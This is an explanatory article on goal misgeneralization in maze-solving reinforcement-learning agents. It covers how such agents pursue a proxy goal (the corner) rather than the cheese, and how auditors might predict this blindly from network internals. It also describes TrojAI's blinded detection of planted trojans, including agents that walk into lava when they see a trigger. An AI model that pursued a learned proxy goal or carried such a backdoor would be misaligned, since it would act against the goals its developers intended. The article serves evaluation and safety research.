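# Predicting goal misgeneralization in maze agents from their internals

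## The maze agents and how their goal goes wrong

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A much-studied example is a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is always in or near the top-right corner. When researchers later put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse often passes the turn that leads to it and heads for the corner instead. It finds its way there without trouble, even though the maze is unfamiliar.

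The mouse was trained by reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and occasionally receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent here is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It is a policy network, which means it takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The designer supplies a reward for reaching the cheese, and the algorithm favours whatever weights earn it, but nothing in this procedure writes a goal into the weights.

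Several goals may earn the reward equally well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a proxy goal as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. For the mouse, the intended goal is reaching the cheese and the obvious proxy goal is reaching the corner. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety guarantees depend on predicting such behaviour, because deployed agents will meet situations that were not in their training. The mouse is a convenient test case because its world is easy to picture and its network is small enough to examine in detail.

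### The game and the network

The experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. It adapts Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In the Maze game, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Kruskal's algorithm generates them by opening walls at random between cells that aren't yet connected, so the finished maze has no loops and only one shortest route joins any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left.

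In the original game, the cheese is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the top-right corner, and in further runs they placed it at random within the top-right n by n squares, where n is the region size and n=1 is the corner square. They trained a separate network for each n, normally on 100,000 mazes and for 200 million steps of play. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the networks. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much one update can change the policy.

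Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the internals of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Each network has 3.5 million parameters and receives the whole maze as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Fifteen convolutional layers process the image. Each layer slides small learned filters across a grid and computes how well the pattern at each position matches each filter. A flatten step then turns the resulting grids into one long list of numbers, and a linear layer computes weighted sums of that list. Two more linear layers, called heads, produce the outputs. The policy head gives the probabilities of five actions (the four moves and staying put), and the value head estimates how much reward is still to come.

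An activation is a single number the network computes for a given image, and a channel is the grid of activations that one learned filter produces. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations per image. Up to the flatten step, channels keep the layout of the maze, so an activation at the top right of a channel corresponds to the top right of the image. This makes the network easier to inspect than most. Mini and colleagues found that some of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese.

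The network also has no memory, so its next move depends only on the current image. Anyone with the weights could therefore compute its behaviour in any maze, including one where the cheese has been moved. But that would be running the test, and the interesting case is an inspector who has to predict the result without running it.

An inspector who relies on the value head, which estimates how promising each position is, could misjudge the policy's goal. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent runs from left to right towards a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the coin always beside the wall at the far end, then made that wall permeable. The value head gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent through the wall in all 114 cases where the agent got that far. The two heads had different proxy goals even though they share most of the network.

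### What happens when the cheese moves

We call a maze a training maze if the cheese is inside the training region and a moved-cheese maze if it is outside. In moved-cheese mazes, the n=1 agent ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner, which we call corner-seeking. Langosco and colleagues report that their results hold across several random seeds, so one unlucky training run does not explain them.

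What separates this from an ordinary breakdown is the competence. An agent that froze or wandered at random in a new maze would show a failure of capability. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent optimizing some reward function R, and averages over the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

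Here η_agt(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), averages in the same way over "devices", which follow fixed rules for responding to observations without pursuing a goal. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its paths.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths in an open 20 by 20 grid. For paths that ran efficiently to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means a better fit). For paths that mostly wandered, the figures were 72 and 69, which gave a probability of about 7% that an agent had produced them. The definition therefore sorts the two failures correctly in this toy case. They acknowledge that it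 is hard to apply in rich environments, where there is no obvious prior over goals and the calculations become intractable. The mazes don't require these calculations, because one can see the failure by watching where the mouse goes.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would make it perform well. It is not clear that the n=1 mouse meets this requirement, because although it can navigate, it has never had to find cheese anywhere except the corner.

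Neither definition refers to the network's internals. Shah and colleagues state that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal. Someone inspecting the mouse's network therefore has to predict where the mouse goes, and finding something in the activations that looks like a goal is useful only to the extent that it helps them do so.

Describing the agent's goal as reaching the corner is an interpretation of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues offer it as a plausible description and grant that other goals might fit the same paths. For CoinRun, they ran extra experiments to choose between two candidate goals, "move right" and "move to the wall". In the mazes, the corner description doesn't always fit. Mini and colleagues show an n=5 agent that heads towards the top right and then settles short of the corner. A prediction that it would go to the top-right square would be wrong for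 that maze, even though it describes the general tendency correctly.

### From one square to a region

At n=1, the fully confounded case, the cheese is in the corner in every training maze. A policy that follows the cheese and one that follows the corner therefore take the same steps and collect the same reward, so watching the agent in training mazes can't distinguish them. Any evidence about what the agent will do when the cheese is moved has to come from its internals or from general knowledge of what such networks tend to learn.

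General knowledge also doesn't make it obvious that an agent will head for the corner. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, but one could have argued beforehand that following the cheese was the simpler solution. The cheese is a distinctive object in plain view, whereas the top-right square sits at different pixels in mazes of different sizes, and locating it takes some computation over the whole image.

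At n=5 the two goals only roughly coincide. The cheese may lie anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so a mouse that ran to the corner and stopped there would often go unrewarded. To score well, it has to respond to the cheese itself, at least over the last few steps. Training leaves open how far from the corner this response extends. The decision square is the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. In a follow-up post on the behaviour of the n=5 agent, Peli Grietzer notes that in almost every maze that can arise in training, the decision square is inside the 5 by 5 region, so the agent hardly ever had to turn away from the corner early and travel a long way to the cheese.

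So a mixed policy, roughly "go to the top-right area and take the cheese once it is near", could earn almost as much reward as a pure cheese-seeker. The training run discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour near the corner would reduce the reward by only about 1%.

In mazes of 5 by 5 squares or smaller, the training region covers the whole maze, so the n=5 agent was trained with cheese in every part of these small mazes. Its training did not include cheese far from the corner in a large maze.

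Langosco and colleagues trained agents with region sizes (n) from 1 to 16 and tested them with the cheese placed anywhere. Performance improved as the region grew, but location still served as a proxy until the region was quite large. They call this somewhat surprising, since the corner is an imperfect guide to reward from n=2 upwards. Regressions by Mini and colleagues also found that the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner, even in the n=15 network.

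Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why an imperfect proxy goal can remain after training. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the reward in only a share α of the training mazes, a policy that pursues it loses at most α on average. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible reward, and α is no larger than ε, training may end with a policy that only seeks the corner. Their theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, which would depend on what is easy to learn with the given network and algorithm.

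They built a similar game with 13 by 13 mazes and the cheese usually at the top left, and varied how often the cheese lay elsewhere in training. Under standard training, the agents kept misgeneralizing until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the mazes. In another experiment, they restricted the cheese in those mazes to a c by c region around the corner. Standard training then did poorly on freely placed cheese for every c they tried. Langosco and colleagues did see an improvement with a larger region, but they drew the cheese position from that region in every maze, while here the remaining mazes still had the cheese exactly in the corner. How well the agents generalize seems to depend on how often the cheese is away from the corner in training, as well as how far away it is.

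### An agent that usually finds the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined networks with n from 1 to 15. The n=1 and n=2 agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region, but the n=5 agent often did. The n=5 agent became the main subject of their study and of most later inspection.

To measure how often the n=5 agent reaches the cheese, the researchers recorded one run in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square because the cheese was on the way to the corner, so the agent had no choice to make. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region, because they wanted to study behaviour outside training conditions. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

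This figure covers only mazes that force a choice, so it doesn't directly measure success over all mazes, many of which are easy. The other 28.6%, about 1,500 runs, include some in which the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Monte MacDiarmid, a co-author of the study, found that the success rate also varied strongly with the position of the cheese relative to the corner. It was perfect within the 5 by 5 training region and varied non-linearly with distance outside it. MacDiarmid adds that his plot of these results does not show that distance causes the difference. Other features of a maze also help to predict the choice.

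Predicting behaviour from internals is therefore a rather different problem for each of the two agents. For n=1, "it will go to the corner and ignore the cheese" is a correct forecast, even though nothing in the agent's training behaviour supports it over the alternative. For n=5, the same forecast is wrong in most of the mazes that force a choice. Someone who knew nothing about the network and always answered "it gets the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A forecast from the internals has to do better than that, presumably by specifying, for each maze, whether the mouse will turn off at the decision square or carry on.

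Both agents look flawless in their training mazes, but the researchers who studied their internals already knew that they go wrong in other mazes. What could someone have predicted from only the weights and the training mazes, without knowing that the mouse runs past its cheese?

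## Setting up a fair advance prediction

An advance prediction is a forecast recorded before its author has seen, or read about, how the agent behaves in mazes where the cheese has been moved. An explanation found in the agent's internals afterwards is a retrospective demonstration. It may be correct and useful, but it can't show that the same search would have succeeded if nobody had known what to look for.

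Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, point out that people who study the internals of networks usually test their understanding by changing something inside the network and predicting the effect. They rarely predict what the unmodified network will do with new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about internals can serve as an evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An audit therefore needs a claim that could turn out false, such as "The mouse will pass the turn to the cheese in at least 80% of mazes with a decision square", rather than "The corner matters to this network", which is too vague to be proved wrong.

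### What to forecast

The easiest thing to forecast is which proxy goal the agent has learned, but there are usually only a few candidates, so a forecaster can easily be right by luck. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A forecaster who guessed at random between colour and shape would have had a 50% chance of being right. Forecasters should therefore list the candidates in advance and give each a probability.

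Predicting how often the agent will pursue the proxy goal over the cheese is harder, and the rate is undefined until someone specifies the set of mazes. The n=5 agent's 71.4% success rate, for instance, would not hold over all possible mazes. The forecast also has to allow for runs that end at neither the cheese nor the corner. Brown and Young, whose maze agents choose between two coloured shapes, record which shape the agent reaches first, or that it reaches neither within 200 steps. The same three categories would suit the mouse's runs.

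The hardest part is predicting in which mazes the agent will follow the proxy goal, since this takes a separate probability for each maze. The agent's choice is at least partly predictable from the maze, as Mini and colleagues fitted a regression on three distances in the maze and predicted the n=5 agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. But they fitted it to the agent's own runs in mazes where the cheese had been moved. The regression can predict what the agent will do in new mazes only because its failures have already been recorded, and an advance prediction would have to be made without those runs.

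### What the auditor may look at

An auditor has the weights in every version of the test, but the versions differ in which images the auditor may feed through the network.

Under the strictest rule, the auditor may use only training mazes. At n=1 this leaves a serious ambiguity. The cheese is always in the top right corner, so a channel that is active there might mark the cheese or the corner. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in a translation model. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word may respond to doctors or to men, and no example in that data can show which. For the maze agent, the auditor would have to resolve the ambiguity by examining how the network computes the channel or how later layers use it.

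A looser rule allows edited inputs, such as a training maze with the cheese erased. The n=1 agent never saw a maze without cheese in training. If it still runs to the corner, seeing the cheese can't be what leads it there. This doesn't show what the agent will do when the cheese is somewhere else, because it might follow cheese whenever it sees some and go to the corner otherwise. The n=5 agent behaves roughly like this when the cheese is near. Edits also help with reading activations. Mini and colleagues subtract the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, which isolates the cheese's contribution at that point in the network. In an audit under this rule, the cheese would have to be inside the training region before any edit.

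Watching the mouse run through a maze with no cheese is a behavioural test, though of a different situation from the one the auditor has to forecast. A fair audit can include this test, but should report separately how much the auditor learned from the run and how much from the internals, because the auditor might otherwise make a good forecast without having learned anything from the internals.

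The loosest rule allows moved-cheese mazes, on condition that the auditor reads only activations and never looks at the agent's moves. This condition achieves very little. Let h be the list of activations that enters the policy head for some image. The head computes one score for each of the five actions, z = Wh + b, where W and b are weights the auditor has. The probability of action a is then

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

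So anyone who has h can compute the agent's next move with one multiplication. Activations from an earlier layer take longer to convert, but the remaining layers are also known and can be used to compute the move. The agent has no memory, so one such calculation at the decision square shows which way it is likely to turn. A probe trained to predict the move from mid-network activations is a rough copy of the layers that follow. The rule has to restrict which images the auditor can use, because the auditor could still compute the move if the rule restricted only what they read from those images.

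Much of the published work on the mouse falls under this loosest rule. Mini and colleagues found their cheese-tracking channels by placing the cheese at different positions in the same maze and looking at the activations. This is a sensible way to learn how the network works, but it can't show what an auditor would have found in the training mazes.

Timing matters as well as access. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask for help when the coin was no longer in its usual place. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after the agent had already made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. A signal that appears only after mistakes is not an advance prediction, though it may be of some use as an alarm.

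### How the answer leaks into the search

Leakage occurs when knowledge of the failure influences the audit's choice of inputs, features or hypotheses. Statisticians call a general form of this double dipping, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines as naively using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In 1992, Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". One way to avoid double dipping is to test only hypotheses fixed before anyone saw the data.

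Jacob Hilton, the lead author of an earlier study of what CoinRun agents see, identified a case of it in a comment on an early CoinRun study. The researchers wanted to know which features of the image the value head relied on once the coin had moved. The analysis had two steps:

1. They picked out the most important directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, and it may correspond to something visible such as a coin or an obstacle.
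2. They calculated how much each of these directions contributed to the value head's estimate, which is called attribution.

The directions were chosen, and their attribution measured, in the levels with the moved coin. Hilton worried that a coin direction might still contribute something in those levels, but too little to be chosen. Its attribution would then never be measured, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network did not use the coin. He suggested choosing the directions in the unmodified levels and measuring their attribution in the levels with the moved coin.

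Hilton's remedy would make the selection fair and separate two possible explanations. The coin direction might be less active in the modified levels because the early layers respond differently to them. Or it might be just as active but have less influence on the value estimate because the later layers respond differently. Hilton thought both probably contributed. His remedy isn't enough for an advance prediction, though, because the second step still uses levels with a moved coin. An auditor would have to complete both steps in training levels and then commit to a forecast.

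Hilton noticed two other problems that could mislead an auditor. The agent had been trained on the original CoinRun, but the modified levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the test changed more than the position of the coin. Moved-cheese mazes should differ from training mazes only in the position of the cheese. The study also interpreted features from the images that activated them most strongly. These images are extreme cases, so coins might appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

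In the maze work, knowledge of the failure influenced the study even earlier, since Mini and colleagues say they chose their network because it misgeneralizes. An auditor who receives a network for that reason already knows the most important fact about it. That knowledge makes the decision square the obvious place to look and the corner the obvious alternative to the cheese as a goal. It can also affect the details of an experiment. When Mini and colleagues edited a single activation to redirect the mouse, they tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze. These choices do not make their findings wrong, but each would have been harder for someone who had only seen the mouse reach the cheese every time.

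The published networks are no longer much use for a blind test, because anyone qualified to inspect them has probably read where the mouse goes. A new test would need freshly trained agents, preferably with a proxy goal that the auditors can't guess from the literature.

### A blinded test with matched networks

In a test of advance predictions, each network counts as one data point. The n=5 agent has one set of weights no matter how many mazes it runs, so an auditor who correctly forecasts that it usually gets the cheese has made one correct prediction.

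The more networks a test includes, the less likely an auditor is to score well by luck. Suppose half the networks in a test seek the corner and the auditor has to say which ones. An auditor who guesses by coin toss would be right half the time with a single network. With 10 networks, the auditor would get 8 or more right about 5% of the time, and with 20, 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A useful test could therefore be fairly small, as long as the networks are separate cases.

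The 15 networks that Mini and colleagues drew on are a problematic sample for this test because each has a different region size, n. The networks get better at finding the cheese as n increases, and anyone who sees the training mazes can work out n. A forecaster could therefore probably predict fairly well by ranking the networks by n, without examining any of them. If an auditor who inspected the activations did equally well, it would be hard to attribute any of that success to the activations.

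Li and colleagues measured this problem in a different setting. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings were consistent with two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. All the networks classified strings like those in training almost perfectly, but they followed different rules on strings where the two disagree. Li and colleagues then tried to predict which networks would follow the nesting rule, using only attention patterns on strings like those in training. These patterns show which parts of the string the network uses for its answer.

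The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule ranks above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the forecaster used | Networks split at random | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A rule about one kind of attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
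| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If Li and colleagues had only split the networks at random, inspecting the internals would have looked pointless. In that comparison, the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) predicted the rule better than anything inside the network. When they held out every network with a given depth and weight decay, those settings became nearly useless, while the internals kept much of their predictive value.

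A second experiment is closer to the kind of prediction required for the mouse. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models shared one configuration and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on sentences like those in training, yet they generalized differently. One attention pattern predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which models would follow the grammatical rule. This is good evidence that a model's internals can help predict how it will generalize. It is still weaker evidence than a blind forecast would be, because the researchers knew both candidate rules when they chose what to look for.

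Li and colleagues also found that a feature can predict a behavior well without causing it. Some attention patterns were correlated with the nesting rule, but the networks followed the rule more closely when the researchers flattened those patterns. A forecasting test should therefore reward a correct forecast even if the auditor's explanation is wrong.

Matched maze agents would have the same architecture, the same region size and similar training scores, but behave differently once the cheese moves. Changing only the random seed may not produce such agents, since Langosco and colleagues found the misbehaviour to be consistent across seeds. A small change to the training data looks more promising. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalization. Someone could train maze agents with and without a few mazes where the cheese is placed at random,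 then show the auditors only mazes with the cheese in the corner, where all the agents do equally well. The agents should start from separate random weights, because auditors could compare agents from one parent network to find what had changed, and a real audit may not allow that comparison.

TrojAI, a large programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has already run similar blind tests of inspection, though for a different fault. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams wrote programs to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network and that a trigger in the input sets off. Some of the networks were agents in small grid worlds, trained with PPO like the mouse. A clean agent walked to a green goal square, while a trojaned one walked into lava when it saw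 the trigger.

The evaluators divided the networks, not the inputs, into training, test and holdout sets. They published the training set but kept the test set on their own machines, where the teams' programs ran without internet access, so that nobody could study the test networks by hand. Some information still got out, because teams could submit a new program roughly every 12 hours, see its score, and improve their scores by trial and error. The holdout set let the evaluators check how much teams had gained this way.

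The maze test would need similar custody and limits on inputs, because a program with the weights could generate its own moved-cheese maze and run the network on it. One person would train the agents, run them in moved-cheese mazes and seal the results. The auditors would submit their methods, receive readings from permitted images only, and record their forecasts before anyone opened the results. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends that researchers choose the analyses and networks in advance and report every planned test. That would stop an auditor from trying twenty methods and publishing only the one that happened to work.

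TrojAI is an imperfect precedent because its teams were looking for deliberately planted backdoors and had examples of networks with and without them. No blinded study of this kind appears to have been published on maze agents. A public questionnaire collected forecasts about the n=5 agent, and researchers have run blind audits of language models, but neither shows whether inspecting a maze network gives better predictions than guessing.

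### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that the mouse will reach the cheese in a given maze, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over the mazes. The log loss is the average of −ln p where the mouse reached the cheese and −ln(1 − p) where it didn't. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster expects the lowest score from stating the probability they believe.

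Take the n=5 agent and a forecaster who says 0.714 for every maze. In the 71.4% of mazes where the mouse reaches the cheese, the squared error is 0.286², or about 0.082. In the rest it is 0.714², or about 0.510. The weighted average is 0.204, and the same calculation for the log loss gives 0.599. Other forecasts for the same mazes compare as follows:

| Probability given to reaching the cheese | Brier score | Log loss |
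|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every maze | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.714 in every maze | 0.204 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 in every maze | 0.280 | 1.324 |
| 0.01 in every maze | 0.700 | 3.291 |
| 0.95 in half of the mazes and 0.478 in the others, both matching the true frequencies | 0.149 | 0.445 |

The fourth forecast, that the mouse will almost never reach the cheese, suits the n=1 agent but does very badly here. The last forecast comes from an imaginary inspector who can tell which half of the mazes are nearly safe. Counting correct answers would hide most of what this inspector knows, because their yes-or-no answers would be right in about 73.6% of mazes, only slightly more than the 71.4% for always answering yes.

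The Brier score also separates how well a forecaster predicts how often the mouse reaches the cheese from how well they predict in which mazes it does. If the true frequency is b and a forecaster gives probability q for every maze, the score is b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The second term is the penalty for getting the frequency wrong. For a forecaster who always says 0.5, it raises the score from 0.204 to 0.250. To score below b(1 − b), a forecaster must distinguish mazes where the mouse is more likely to reach the cheese from those where it is less likely.

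TrojAI's experience suggests using more than one score. It began with log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean network a 0.999 chance of containing a trojan produces a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a 0.9 chance. According to Reese and colleagues, teams put considerable effort into adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. One team got the best log loss of a round, 0.147, with a program that gave only two different scores. Another submission from the same team ranked the networks better, with an AUROC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse log loss of 0.244. TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure. For the mouse, AUROC would be enough to compare matched networks, but it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, so a forecast of how often the mouse misses the cheese still needs a Brier score or log loss. Either should be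 averaged within each network first and then across networks.

The constant forecast behind the 0.204 figure relies on leaked information, because nobody could have known the 71.4% rate before running the agent in moved-cheese mazes. Beating that forecast would show that an inspector can tell mazes apart, but an inspector who fell short might still have predicted better than anyone else could have in advance. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who knows the region size, the architecture and the training scores but has not seen any activations.

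## Forecasting from the training setup and from behaviour alone

Inspecting the network is worthwhile only if it leads to better predictions than a forecaster could make from the training setup and from how similar agents have behaved.

### When training leaves the goal open

Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort mazes by whether they could expose a proxy goal. Let V_true(π; θ) be the average discounted reward that a policy π earns in maze θ under the intended goal, and V_proxy(π; θ) the same under the proxy goal. A maze is non-distinguishing if

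argmax_π V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_true(π; θ)

In some mazes, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training in them never penalizes the proxy goal. If the proxy goal is "reach the corner" and the intended goal is "reach the cheese", this is true of any maze with the cheese in the corner square.

A maze is possibly C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true reward by more than C. We say "possibly" because another policy that is optimal for the proxy goal may lose no true reward. In an open room, for example, several equally short routes lead to the corner, and only some of them cross the cheese. The mouse's mazes have no loops, so this rarely matters, and the distinguishing mazes are roughly those with a decision square.

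With these definitions we can state their theorem exactly. As before, rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and ε is the shortfall at which training may stop. Here "distinguishing" means C-distinguishing, all other mazes are non-distinguishing, and the share rises to β after training. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that training could accept,

V_true(π; training) ≥ max V_true(training) − ε,

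but that is optimal for the proxy goal in the new mazes and does badly at the intended one:

V_true(π; new) < max V_true(new) − βC

One such policy pursues the proxy goal, the corner, in every maze. If α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.95 and C = 0.9, this policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 in the new mazes. If α is 0.05 instead, a policy that loses more than 0.9 in every distinguishing maze loses more than 0.045 on average in training, so training to within 0.02 would rule it out. Other bad policies could still survive, such as one that runs to the corner in only two fifths of the distinguishing mazes and so loses at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

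For the n=1 mouse, α is zero, so even perfect training could produce a corner-seeker. For the n=5 mouse, α depends on the proxy goal. It is large for "reach the corner square", and the theorem doesn't apply, but it is close to zero for "go to the top-right area, then take the cheese". The forecaster therefore has to guess the right proxy goal before the theorem is useful.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely misgeneralization is, and experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this depends heavily on the game. They trained agents in three games, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on none or only these levels. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, standard training kept producing corner-seekers until the share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a game where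 the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the third game, where the cheese normally sits on a dish and the proxy goal is to go to the dish, a share of about 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal. The theorem applies in the same way to all three games, so the tenfold difference must come from what is easy to learn in each.

A forecaster who knows these results, and knows that a new agent was trained only with cheese in the corner, can predict with fair confidence that it will seek the corner. But the forecaster can predict this only because other people have already trained similar agents and tested them with the cheese elsewhere.

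It also depends on how training chose its mazes. The thresholds above are for training on a fixed mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared fixed-mixture training with methods based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the current policy earns there. These methods store mazes with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the mazes that distinguish the two goals, so a few such mazes soon make up much of its training. In theory, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret can't fall more than ε short under any mixture of the same mazes.

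In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seekers when only 1% of the mazes in the original mixture were distinguishing. But in the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated regret poorly. And if the original mixture contains no distinguishing mazes, a regret-based method can find them only if it can create them, for example by randomly editing the mazes it has. A forecaster who knew α but not the training method could therefore easily predict the wrong goal.

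### Forecasts by people who knew only the setup

In early 2023, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to forecast how the n=5 agent would behave with the cheese outside its training region. Turner supervised the study by Mini and colleagues, and he posted the invitation shortly before the team published its results. He told readers the architecture, the reward, the training region and the range of maze sizes, and that the agent reliably reached the cheese in training. Four readers posted forecasts in the comments.

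All four expected a mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking:

- One thought the mouse would go to the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese.
- Another also expected a threshold, and thought that cheese below or to the left of the mouse would attract it less.
- A third expected the mouse to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, but to go to the top-right region first in very large ones. This commenter was 75% confident that in very large mazes it would find cheese in the top-left or bottom-right less than a third of the time.
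- The fourth would have been surprised if the mouse got cheese outside the favoured quadrant more than 30% of the time.

The predictions were right about the general pattern. In one maze that Mini and colleagues analyse in detail, the mouse goes to the cheese from nearby squares and otherwise heads for the top right. The predictions were less accurate about the details. Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth, without the threshold that two commenters expected. The first commenter also thought that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and path length would not, but the evidence was stronger for path length.

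The mouse reaches the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that force a choice, a rate none of the four commenters estimated. The third and fourth gave low figures for particular parts of the maze, so the overall rate doesn't show whether they were right. It does suggest that "it mostly goes to the corner" would have been too pessimistic a summary for this agent.

The fourth commenter also gave probabilities that particular distances would affect the mouse's choice with the other distances held fixed. Two of the highest were 90% for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square and 92% for the number of steps between them. Shorter distances were supposed to make the mouse more likely to take the cheese. The straight-line forecast came true. The step count had the expected effect on its own, but the opposite effect when Grietzer included the other distances. The step-count forecast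 therefore appears to have failed, though the distances are so closely related that the reversal may mean nothing and the question may have had no clear answer.

Questions about the network's internals were even harder to settle. TurnTrout asked how likely it was that the agent had a single objective that it planned towards, several goals that different situations activate, or something weirder. Commenters who answered gave the single objective 10% or less and most of the remaining probability to "something weirder". Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context. But one can describe the same network in several ways, and one commenter replied "conclude what you want" when asked what the team would conclude.

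The questionnaire was a serious attempt at advance prediction. TurnTrout promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the announcement as evidence. Another commenter suggested making forecasts conditional on stated assumptions, because forecasters could otherwise explain away a failed forecast and keep the assumption behind it.

Still, respondents had many hints about the failure. The opening sentence described the network as one of the "goal misgeneralization agents", so every respondent knew that it failed. The definition of a decision square gave the corner as the alternative to the cheese, and a later question was whether the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. One commenter had also talked with the team about its results. The answers therefore show that people can guess what form a failure takes once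 they know there is one, but not that the same people would have predicted a failure in an agent that looked flawless.

Grietzer's post on the statistics later drew forecasts about other agents. One commenter predicted that the n=15 agent would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time. A team member called this a nice prediction and replied with the success rates that Langosco and colleagues had already published. The two disagreed about DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The commenter would have bet at even odds that an agent trained with it on the n=5 mazes would reach freely placed cheese more than 90% of the time, which would have somewhat surprised the team member. Forecasting from the setup seems fairly easy when similar agents have already been tested, and much harder when the algorithm changes.

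### Predicting the choice from distances

Researchers can run the agent in moved-cheese mazes, then look for features of the maze that predict its choice. Mini and colleagues did this for the n=5 agent, using the 5,239 runs behind the 71.4% figure and 11 candidate features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5 by 5 region), measured both in a straight line and in steps through the maze. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the game grid.

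They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)))

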